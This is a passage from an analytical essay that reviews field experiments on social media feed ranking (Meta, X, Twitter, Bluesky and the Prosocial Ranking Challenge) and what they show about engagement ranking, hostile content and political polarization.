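If *h* is two weeks, 99% of the effect disappears in three months, and an experiment would show a change of nearly all 10 degrees. If *h* is five years, only 3.4% disappears, and the experiment would show a change of 0.34 degrees, or about 0.013 SD, which is too small for even Nyhan and colleagues to have detected reliably.

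Nyhan and colleagues cite research showing that information often has small and temporary effects on opinions, which supports a short *h*. But much of that research concerns brief exposures, such as campaign advertisements and fact-checks. Reading hostile posts every day for ten years may change people more durably, as growing up in a partisan household presumably does. No experiment has tested this on a feed, and few people would volunteer for one that lasted ten years.

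### Effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes

All of these experiments changed the feeds of individual users. Each had about 23,000 participants among 231 million monthly users in the United States, or roughly one user in 10,000. Everyone else kept posting, sharing and campaigning as before.

Let Y(own, others) be the size of Ana's partisan gap when she has one kind of feed and other people have another, with A for the ranked feed and C for the chronological one. The experiment estimates

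Y(C, A) − Y(A, A)

while someone who wants to know what ranking has done to the country needs

Y(C, C) − Y(A, A)

The first quantity leaves out the difference between Y(C, C) and Y(C, A), which is the effect on Ana of changing everyone else's feed after hers has changed. In an invented example, her gap is 50 degrees now, but it would be 49 if she alone got a chronological feed and 44 if everyone did. A perfect experiment on individuals would measure a reduction of 1 degree, although the ranker caused 6 degrees of the gap.

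Such a difference could have several causes. One is that creators may respond to ranking by writing angrier posts, which both groups in an experiment then see. Milli and colleagues make this point about the study by Guess and colleagues, using the economists' term "general equilibrium" effects. Another is that Ana's friends choose what to share from their own ranked feeds, so she still sees some of what the algorithm selected. Iyer lists this among the explanations that Guess and colleagues gave for their null result.

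Some of Facebook's effect on a user may reach her outside her own feed. A newspaper may write its headlines for Facebook, or her brother may repeat at dinner what he read there. Leaving the platform doesn't protect her from either, so the deactivation experiment doesn't measure these effects any more than the feed experiments do.

The missing part could also have the opposite sign. Chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content, and if everyone had one, false stories that Facebook's penalties now hold back might spread from friend to friend. Ana's gap might be 49 degrees if she alone switches and 52 if everyone does. Creators would also learn to exploit the new rule, probably by posting more often, since a chronological feed shows the newest posts first.

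Critics of the Meta studies are right that the null results can't rule out large system-wide effects. But that objection would apply equally to any experiment on individuals, whatever it found, so it justifies uncertainty about system-wide harm, not the claim that such harm exists.

To measure the missing part, a platform would have to change the feeds of whole communities and compare them with communities that kept the old ranking. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that real-world experiments on platform features generally need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Towns would provide a reasonably large sample, but people in every town read the same national politicians and newspapers, who would have little reason to change their style for a few towns. A platform could instead change the feeds of whole countries, but it would have only a few dozen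 to compare, each with its own parties and elections, and the estimate would be far less precise than one from 23,000 individuals.

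## An independent experiment: switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments could only test removing the ranked feed from people who had been using one, often for years. X lets its users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Four researchers at European universities used this option to also test switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, without needing X's cooperation. After seven weeks, the people who made that switch held slightly more conservative views on several current issues than similar people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

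### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited participants through the polling firm YouGov. All were Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, about 76% said they used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and return for a second survey. The main sample is the 4,965 people who returned.

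Among people who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithm and 626 stayed. Among those who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed. Switching was assigned at random, so the people who stayed on each feed are a control group for those who left it. Comparisons between people who began on different feeds are less reliable, because people had chosen their starting feeds themselves.

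About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension, it recorded 89% on the right feed. About 22% dropped out before the second survey, at almost the same rate for both assigned feeds. People who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than people who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%), but the researchers calculated how much selective dropout could have affected their results and concluded that it doesn't explain them.

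### Effects in each direction

Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved an index of all the questions about policy and current news 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That shift would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

The table gives all four groups' average answers to some of the questions used in the index. "Republican issues" here means subjects such as inflation, immigration and crime.

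| Outcome | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched on | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on increased these figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. Switching it off changed none of them by more than about 1 point, and none of those changes was significant. Engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which was also not significant.

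A significant result and a nonsignificant one don't necessarily differ from each other, so the asymmetry needs its own test. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the index should have fallen by 0.12 SD. Instead it rose by 0.017 SD, with a confidence interval, implied by the published p-value, from about −0.03 to 0.06. A rough calculation puts the asymmetry at 0.14 SD, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.24. It is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling error, although its size is uncertain.

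Neither switch had a detectable effect on the researchers' combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (−0.004 SD for switching on, 0.002 SD for switching off). The interval for switching on extends only about 0.04 SD either side of zero, which rules out an effect as large as the one on the index. But few people change parties in seven weeks, so a measure that includes party identity may lag behind a change in feelings.

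Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift in opinions, while Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm moved Republicans further from Democrats on these issues without making partisans like each other less.

### Why the effect might persist

The proposed explanation is that people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them and keep following them after it is switched off. To test this, the researchers first recorded what the algorithm showed. Their browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each of a user's two feeds, and a language model classified the posts by politics and type of account.

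The chronological and algorithmic feeds differed more in the types of accounts they showed than in political leaning. Posts from news organizations made up 26.7% of the chronological feeds and 11.3% of the algorithmic ones. Posts from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%, and those from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. In the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), Hodler calls it "shocking" that the algorithm promotes activists' simplistic statements over good journalism.

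About half the participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithm followed 0.18 SD more conservative activists (interval 0.05 to 0.32). The figure for conservative accounts of all kinds rose from 8.0% to 11.7%. The article describes these percentages as people's chances of following any conservative account, but the confidence interval is too narrow for a yes-or-no outcome among 556 people, so they are probably the average share of followed accounts that were conservative. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change any of these measures.

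The new follows also changed what people would see without the algorithm. Switching the algorithm on increased the share of conservative posts in people's chronological feeds by 9.0 percentage points, with an interval from 2.6 to 15.5. A chronological feed depends on whom someone follows, so this is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism. But it comes from only the 599 people who ran the extension at the end of the study. If they resembled the full sample, about 145 of them had begun on the chronological feed.

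This would make an experiment that only switches the algorithm off understate the algorithm's effect. Suppose Ana begins on a chronological feed in which 8 of every 100 posts come from conservative activists. The algorithm raises that to 11, and after she follows a few of the activists it reaches 15. When she returns to the chronological feed, it drops only to 13, because she still follows them. Switching the algorithm on therefore adds 7 posts per 100, while switching it off removes only 2. If opinions respond in proportion, an experiment that switches it off would need about twelve times as many people to detect the effect as reliably as one that switches it on.

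The table of answers fits this account, since the three groups that had used the algorithm gave similar answers and the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, asks what a few years of the algorithm could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. On these questions, people who already used it were no more conservative than people who had just spent seven weeks on it, so there is no sign that the effect keeps growing. But this comparison isn't randomized, and the long-term users might have been more liberal to begin with.

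The algorithmic feed was the default, which poses a difficulty for the explanation. Many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before opting out. If a single exposure led people to follow accounts long-term, some of its effect should already have been present in both groups these users were assigned to. They may have opted out before the algorithm took its 2023 form, or avoided following new accounts, but the experiment doesn't establish either.

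Gauthier and colleagues suggest that persistence also helps explain why switching off Meta's algorithm had no detectable political effects. This may be right for opinions on particular issues, but it doesn't explain the null result for affective polarization. On X, affective polarization didn't change even when the algorithm was switched on, so the experiment found no effect that could have persisted.

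### How firm the result is

All the positive political findings come from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. They were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to be white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. The researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. Reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure. For instance, people who chose a chronological feed may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when switched to an algorithmic one.

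The evidence is also weaker than the number of significant results suggests. The p-values for the changes in X use, Republican priorities and views of the Trump investigations are between 0.022 and 0.024. Even if those estimates were exactly right, a repeat of the experiment at the same size would have only about a 62% chance of finding each one significant. Correcting for the article's seven combined measures lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.007 (0.05 divided by seven). The overall index is below that threshold, at 0.004, and the Ukraine measure is right at it. This correction is strict because the measures overlap, and the index, which combines the political questions into a single test, is better evidence than any one of them.

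The several significant answers aren't independent confirmations, because they all rely on the same control group of 626. If that group happened to be a little more liberal than it should have been, every comparison would be off in the same direction. The researchers asked about party and feelings toward the parties beforehand, which guards against a large imbalance. But they asked about Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities only at the end, so they couldn't adjust for participants' initial views on those topics.

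Four academics commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). All considered the study rigorous, and their reservations are about how far it generalizes. Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra warns against extending the result to other networks or to years of use. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid points out that X changes its algorithm constantly, and that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo stresses that the shift was in specific attitudes, not political identities.

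The researchers have published their anonymized data, but no independent reanalysis seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest work is a modelling study, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which estimates that a chronological feed would make online debate less segregated system-wide. That is compatible with the X experiment, but it doesn't test the survey results.

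### Twitter's own experiment

The tilt toward conservative content is older than Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on chronological feeds. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily users, with people who had the ranked feed. They measured how much further ranking carried a set of tweets:

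amplification = (share of ranked users who saw any of the tweets / share of chronological users who did) − 1

"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" examined tweets by national legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six countries, Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference between the parties was not significant.

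When the researchers compared individual politicians, they found no significant association between party and amplification. A party's amplification can differ from that of its politicians because their audiences can overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians, each of whom reaches 100 people without ranking and 200 with it, and nobody sees both without ranking. If the ranked audiences don't overlap either, the party's reach doubles from 200 to 400. If 100 people see both politicians with ranking, the party's reach rises only to 300, so its amplification is 50% even though each politician's is still 100%. Some of the advantage for right-wing parties may therefore reflect differences in audience overlap rather than greater amplification of individual right-wing politicians.

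The results give little evidence that ranking favours the extremes. It generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones. For American news, it amplified partisan sources somewhat more than centrist ones under one set of media ratings, with a slight advantage for the right, but the pattern depended on whose ratings Huszár and colleagues used.

A survey of Twitter's control group could have settled much of the argument about persistence. Twitter had chosen the group's members at random, rather than letting them opt out of ranking, and they had never had a personalized feed. Their opinions could have been compared with those of people who had used ranked feeds for up to four years, but the published study measured only what people saw.

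### Whether engagement caused the shift

The X result is a case of Goodhart's law only if the pursuit of engagement caused the shift and the shift is a loss by the standard of the target, and neither is clear. A move to the right doesn't in itself make the feed less valuable to the user, and some people would welcome it. Life satisfaction didn't change significantly, and the published results don't include participants' judgements of whether their feeds had become better or worse. One could argue that healthy public debate requires opinions that don't depend on a default setting, which would make a shift in either direction harmful, but that standard is contestable.

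The cause is just as hard to identify. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University told Science Media Centre Spain that the change in attitudes may be a "by-product of the attention economy". On this explanation, the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, and in this period that content happened to be more conservative. A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) goes further, arguing that Musk needn't tell his programmers to favour the right once the model has learned that anger holds people's attention.

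The tilt is small enough that a ranker with no political rule could easily produce it. Suppose the candidate posts have the same political mix as the chronological feed, and the ranker shows the top tenth by predicted engagement. Conservative posts would rise from 14.6% to 17.1% if their average predicted engagement were only about 0.11 SD higher than that of other posts. But the feed would look the same if conservative posts were no more engaging than others and someone at X secretly added 0.11 SD to their scores.

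*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that switching to "For you" also brings in posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If conservative accounts make up a larger share of X than of the accounts a typical user follows, drawing on the whole platform would raise the share of conservative posts even if the ranker picked posts at random.

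Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, tried to separate some of these causes, using the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. They counted how many more participants saw each of 2,667 accounts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Right-leaning accounts gained the most. These accounts also posted a higher share of tweets that stir up conflict (30%, against 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones), and Musk replied to or retweeted them about twice as often as expected by chance. Once the researchers controlled for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones.

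This fits the engagement explanation, but it doesn't rule out the owner's influence. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure after the same controls. The effect of Musk's attention is also hard to interpret. Of 376 participants, 94 saw his account in their chronological feed and 179 in their algorithmic one. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm amplified him far more than anyone else. That could be because people engage with him a great deal, or because X gave his posts special treatment. The code that Twitter released in March 2023 contained a label for his tweets, though Efstratiou and colleagues think it was probably used for monitoring. Their study is also correlational, so accounts that attract Musk's attention may differ in other ways that help them spread.

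Other evidence suggests that the tilt depends on the user. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used sock-puppet accounts during the 2024 presidential campaign. X tended to amplify left-leaning figures for left-leaning accounts and right-leaning figures for right-leaning ones. Among real users, however, the mismatch Stanford HAI described between users' feeds and their values was greater for Democrats. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the researchers don't know whether this is because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats engage more with posts they disagree with.

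In the same article, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, offered some support for the second possibility. He wrote that the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that X had since changed it. His account is good evidence that rewarding replies put infuriating posts in people's feeds, but it doesn't explain the shift in opinions. In the 2023 experiment, that shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, who would have found many of the conservative posts agreeable.

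X could separate the explanations by testing one change at a time on random groups of users. It could set the weight on replies to zero for one group, remove any special treatment of particular accounts for a second, and show a third only posts from accounts they follow. If only the first change removed the conservative tilt, the reward for replies would be the likely cause. Outside researchers can't alter X's weights, but they can reorder the posts after X has chosen them.

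## Experiments with rankings that researchers altered or built

Several research teams have altered participants' feeds with browser extensions, small programs that run inside a web browser. Others have written their own rankers for Bluesky, a social network whose open design allows this, or built a small website that imitates a large one.

In the largest of these experiments, a browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts in a participant's Facebook, X or Reddit feed and sent them to the researchers' server, which scored them and returned the feed with some posts moved, removed or added. The platform's own algorithm still did most of the ranking for everyone. The treated and control groups therefore differed only in the researchers' change, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes several things at once.

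Blaming engagement ranking for polarization means claiming both that hostile posts change how people feel and that the ranker picks such posts because they are engaging. An experiment in which researchers themselves move hostile posts up or down can show the first but not the second.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a video site that looked like YouTube. They stocked it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage, along with YouTube's own recommendations for those videos. They then changed the recommendations to create two versions. The slanted version mostly offered videos from the same side as the one the viewer had just watched, while the balanced version offered equal numbers from each side.

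Participants answered a survey, came back a week later, and started from an assigned video that they could watch or skip. The site then offered four more, and they chose one. This continued for up to five videos, and then they answered a second survey. The 2023 version of the paper covers three experiments with 7,851 people, and the 2025 version, published in the journal PNAS, covers four with nearly 9,000.

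The altered recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site. They had no consistently detectable effect on people's views about guns or wages, or on how they felt about the other party.

This design avoids two problems with the YouTube audits. Bots have no preferences, but these participants chose what to watch, and their choices determined what the site offered next. The audits also mostly measured YouTube after it had reduced recommendations of borderline content in 2019. Liu and colleagues made their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones, so that change can't explain their result.

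The main weakness is the short exposure. Five videos in one sitting is a small part of what a regular viewer watches in a year, and Tufekci's claim was about a gradual descent. Liu and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't rule out YouTube as a radicalizing force, because they tested neither long exposure nor especially susceptible people. They also warn that experiments of this size can detect only fairly large effects. If all 9,000 or so participants had been split evenly between two groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect effects no smaller than about 0.06 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower that threshold, but analysing the experiments separately would raise it. The result is good evidence against a large immediate effect of one-sided recommendations, but it provides little evidence about effects of 0.02 or 0.03 SD, the size other feed experiments have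 led us to expect.

### Hostile posts on X, moved down or up

The ten-day experiment on X used as a benchmark for the Meta studies changed how hostile people's feeds were but not the feeds' political balance. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had a language model check each political post for eight things, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight, so one that only mocked the other party might not count.

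The 1,256 people who completed the study were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser in the summer of 2024. At least 5% of each person's feed had to be political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. Piccardi and colleagues divided the participants into two experiments, each with its own control group. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treated groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

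| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the study | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 degrees (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 degrees (−4.53 to −0.59) |
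| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

The two results from the day after the study are each only just significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.036). They are more convincing together, because the experiments had different participants and each effect went in the direction the researchers expected. A rough pooled estimate gives an average shift of 2.3 degrees, with an interval from about 0.8 to 3.8. The effect didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

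Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. The shift in warmth lasted at least until the next day, and nobody measured it after that.

The two shifts are about the same size, although exposure changed by very different amounts. If warmth depended only on the number of hostile posts, adding 23% should have shifted it about a quarter as much as removing 91%. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because they always took the user's side. It is just as likely that the true effects differ and the intervals are too wide to show it.

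The result is also roughly compatible with the one from Facebook, where chronological feeds cut uncivil content by almost half without detectably changing polarization, because the Facebook change removed fewer posts. Participants on X viewed about 158 posts a day, of which 10.6% were hostile, so moving those down removed about 15 a day. Facebook users in the 2020 studies saw about eight uncivil posts a day, and halving that removes four. If the effect is proportional to the number of posts removed, Facebook users should have warmed to the other party by about 0.6 degrees, or 0.02 SD, which is around the smallest effect the Meta experiments could reliably detect. The two teams defined their categories differently, so this comparison shows only that the results needn't conflict.

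Piccardi and colleagues offer another explanation for the earlier null results, which is that the Meta experiments changed which side posts came from or the order of the whole feed, and so altered hostile content only incidentally. Liu's slanted recommendations fit this explanation, since a calm video against gun control is slanted but not hostile. The explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in platform, length and outcome, and no experiment has varied slant and hostility separately for the same users.

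### Whether engagement is what selects hostile posts

So hostile posts can probably change people's feelings a little. Piccardi's experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm promotes such posts because people engage with them, and one of its secondary analyses suggests otherwise. Political posts got more engagement than nonpolitical ones, but among political posts, the hostile ones got no more than the rest. Based on this result, a ranker that optimized only for engagement would not favor a furious post about immigration over a temperate one.

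Piccardi and colleagues argue that engagement ranking probably amplifies hostile posts anyway, because it amplifies politics and a third of the political posts were hostile. The arithmetic supports this. Political posts made up 32% of participants' feeds. If ranking raised that share to a little over 39% and a third of them were still hostile, exposure to hostile posts would rise by 23%, as much as in the experiment. But this would also add two milder political posts for every hostile one, a combination the experiment didn't test.

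The secondary analysis is weak evidence in either direction because it covers only posts that X had already chosen to show. If the ranker selects only posts with high predicted engagement, a temperate post has to be unusually interesting to be included. Temperate and hostile posts could then get equal engagement within the feed even if hostile ones get much more across the whole platform. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but short professionals are about as good as tall ones because they needed other strengths to be selected.

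Other evidence suggests that hostility does attract engagement. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranker selected more emotional and more hostile tweets than a chronological feed did, even after accounting for whom each person followed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment that found a causal link between toxic content and engagement. But outsiders couldn't see all of Twitter's ranker, so comparing the two feeds can't prove that it selected those tweets for engagement.

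William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues avoided this by writing the ranker themselves. According to the university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans active on Bluesky and randomly assigned each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, imitating X and Meta. Another was chronological. The third, which the team calls "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. Nature published the results in 2026.

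Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained more toxic political content and more posts that were moralizing, emotional or about conflict between groups. Moral outrage and political content rose most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The researchers chose the objective on Bluesky themselves, so nobody could suspect an owner of secretly favouring one side. The experiment is the best available evidence that an engagement objective by itself selects outraged and political posts.

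A modest difference in predicted engagement can produce such increases. Suppose political posts are a fifth of the candidates, and a ranker shows the top tenth of all candidates by predicted engagement. A 37% rise would then require political posts to score about 0.24 standard deviations higher than other posts on average, and an 80% rise about 0.49. These figures depend on invented assumptions, but they show how a weak preference for politics among users can make political posts noticeably more common in the feed.

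The objective stayed the same throughout, but its effect about doubled after the election, presumably because what people wanted to see changed or the supply of posts did. A platform that measured the harm of its engagement ranker in a quiet month could therefore badly underestimate the harm in a tense one.

Brady's figures may also agree with Piccardi's secondary analysis more than they first appear to. If political content and moral outrage rose by about the same percentage, and most of the outrage was political, then the average political post was no angrier in the engagement feed than in the chronological one. The ranker would have been selecting political posts, and outrage would have risen in proportion. The published percentages are too rounded to establish this, but it would explain how engagement ranking can increase the outrage in a feed even when it ranks outraged political posts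 little or no higher than other political posts.

The engagement feed led people to see their network as more hostile toward the other party, especially after the election, and to judge less accurately how acceptable other users found toxic posts. These beliefs about others could matter a good deal, but they differ from a user's own feelings, which Piccardi measured. People's posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that engagement ranking shapes the information environment "more reliably than it shapes individual actions", at least over two months.

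In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady describes how algorithms learn about a feature of human psychology and amplify it until it saturates what people see. His experiment supports the claim that algorithms amplify in this way. But over eight weeks there was little sign that users' behaviour changed, as it would have to if amplification affected them and led them to write angrier posts. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the same ranker might select different material on other platforms.

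### Bridging, and four other ways to rank

Some researchers have proposed ranking posts by something other than engagement. The best-known alternative is bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans approve of one post, while 30% of each party approve of another. If the parties are equal in size, the first post has the higher average approval, 33% to 30%. A bridging ranker might instead score each post by the lower of its two approval rates, which would put the second post ahead, 30% to 6%. The numbers and the rule are illustrative, and real systems use various formulas.

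The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested this idea and several others. Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and his colleagues invited other academics to submit ranking algorithms. They chose three with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied each ranker to its users' desktop feeds on all three platforms studied, Facebook, X and Reddit. About 1,400 people used each ranker, and a control group of about 2,700 kept the platforms' usual rankings.

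| Ranker | What it changed | Affective polarization | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Lower, not significant | Up |
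| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant | Down |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, on topics that suited the user | −0.044 SD | Up |

In their planned main analysis, Stray and colleagues combined all five rankers and found a 0.027 SD reduction in an index of affective polarization. The index combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from the other party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, because they rated the other party slightly higher and their own slightly lower.

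Stray and colleagues equate the thermometer result to about two and a half years of the national rise in polarization, which they put at 0.6 degrees a year. They also compare it with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, but that figure measures only warmth toward the other party. An effect of 0.027 SD would be only about 0.7 degrees by the conversion used earlier for the Meta studies, so answers to the friendship questions may have changed less than the thermometer ratings.

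The result is promising but not very firm. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and three of them changed significantly. They report a p-value below 0.05 for polarization, but a strict correction for ten tests would require one below 0.005. All five estimates show lower polarization, which adds some support, but this would happen about 11% of the time even if none of the rankers had any effect, because the estimates share a control group.

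Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The final survey, in January 2025, received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the groups, but different kinds of people could still have left different groups.

It is harder to say whether bridging was responsible. Diverse Approval comes closest to the usual definition of bridging, but its effect on polarization wasn't significant by itself. Uprank Bridging selected posts for a constructive tone rather than for approval from both parties, and only the version that also moved toxic posts down had a significant effect. Add News, the other ranker with a significant effect, gave people news. Stray and colleagues point out that the two Uprank rankers don't differ significantly,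 and *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's announcement, adds that the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that some change to the feed can reduce polarization than to any particular change.

The announcement contrasts this success with the Meta studies and attributes the difference in results to the different algorithms tested. That may be right, but the numbers barely conflict. Leaving Facebook reduced polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, slightly more than the Challenge's 0.027. The Facebook result was reported as nonsignificant after a correction for the number of outcomes, while the Challenge's pooled estimate passed the usual significance threshold. The apparent disagreement between "no effect" from 2020 and "reduced polarization" from 2026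 is mostly about which side of the significance threshold each estimate fell on.

The rankers had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. The lack of a detectable effect on news knowledge is surprising, because Add News was designed to increase it. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

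### Rankings that fall short of maximum engagement

If a platform's ranker already showed the most engaging feed possible, any change to it would reduce engagement. The Challenge's rankers together cut daily active time by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, which roughly fits that prediction. But on X they increased it by 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds (p < 0.01).

The people who built these rankers weren't trying to increase time on X. They could use only the few dozen posts that X had already chosen, plus any they added, and they lacked X's data on what each user likes. Their rankers still increased time on the site, which suggests that X's own ranking was some way from the maximum, at least by this measure. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has reached the point where any further benefit to society would hurt its business. The weak-optimization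 explanation also predicts that a ranker will fall short on its own proxy.

The increase in time on X is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, X's published score adds up predicted likes, replies and other actions, so a feed could be close to the best possible by that score without maximizing minutes. Second, the extension changed all three platforms at once. If Facebook and Reddit became less appealing, some people may have gone to X instead, which would have increased time there even if its altered feed was no more engaging than before. Assuming the three estimates describe the same people, total time across the platforms fell by a quarter of a minute a day. An experiment that altered only X could show how much of the increase came from the other platforms.

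Piccardi and colleagues altered feeds only on X and found no significant change in the number of visits, the time people spent there, or how often they reposted or liked what they saw. But the differences in reposts and likes weren't small in relative terms. When the extension moved hostile posts down, people reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. When it added hostile posts, both rates were higher than in the control group. As the researchers say, all these differences could be due to chance. They add that any real effect would probably be small, but that seems too confident when the estimated drop in reposts is more than a third. It remains quite possible that hostile posts increase engagement and that X would lose some by removing them.

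Users' satisfaction also did not track their time on the site. Participants in the Challenge reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD on an index of four questions. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of this, with drops of 0.068 and 0.064 SD. Both rankers added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts that people valued, or that the news was upsetting. Another possible explanation, given in the announcement, is that nobody had tested the rankers on users and improved them first.

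Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization and the largest drop in users' reported experience, though its users seem to have spent more time on X. A platform that judged it by time spent would keep it, one that surveyed its users might reject it, and one that cared about partisan hostility would prefer it to the other algorithms tested. What people care about therefore includes several targets, and an algorithm can serve one at the expense of another even when its designers mean well.

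Some rankers avoided this conflict. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization by almost as much as Add News, with no significant drop in user experience. On Bluesky, people with Brady's alternative feed said they enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed did. Both rankers reduced toxic content and favoured some posts over others, without inserting news or unexpected political posts that users hadn't asked for. Two examples are limited evidence, but they suggest that removing unpleasant posts annoys people less than adding posts meant to be good for them.

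### What full deployment might change

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankers would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them, and they give three reasons. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. People who become less polarized may share less polarizing posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. And if constructive posts got more attention, journalists, politicians and other creators would have a reason to write more of them.

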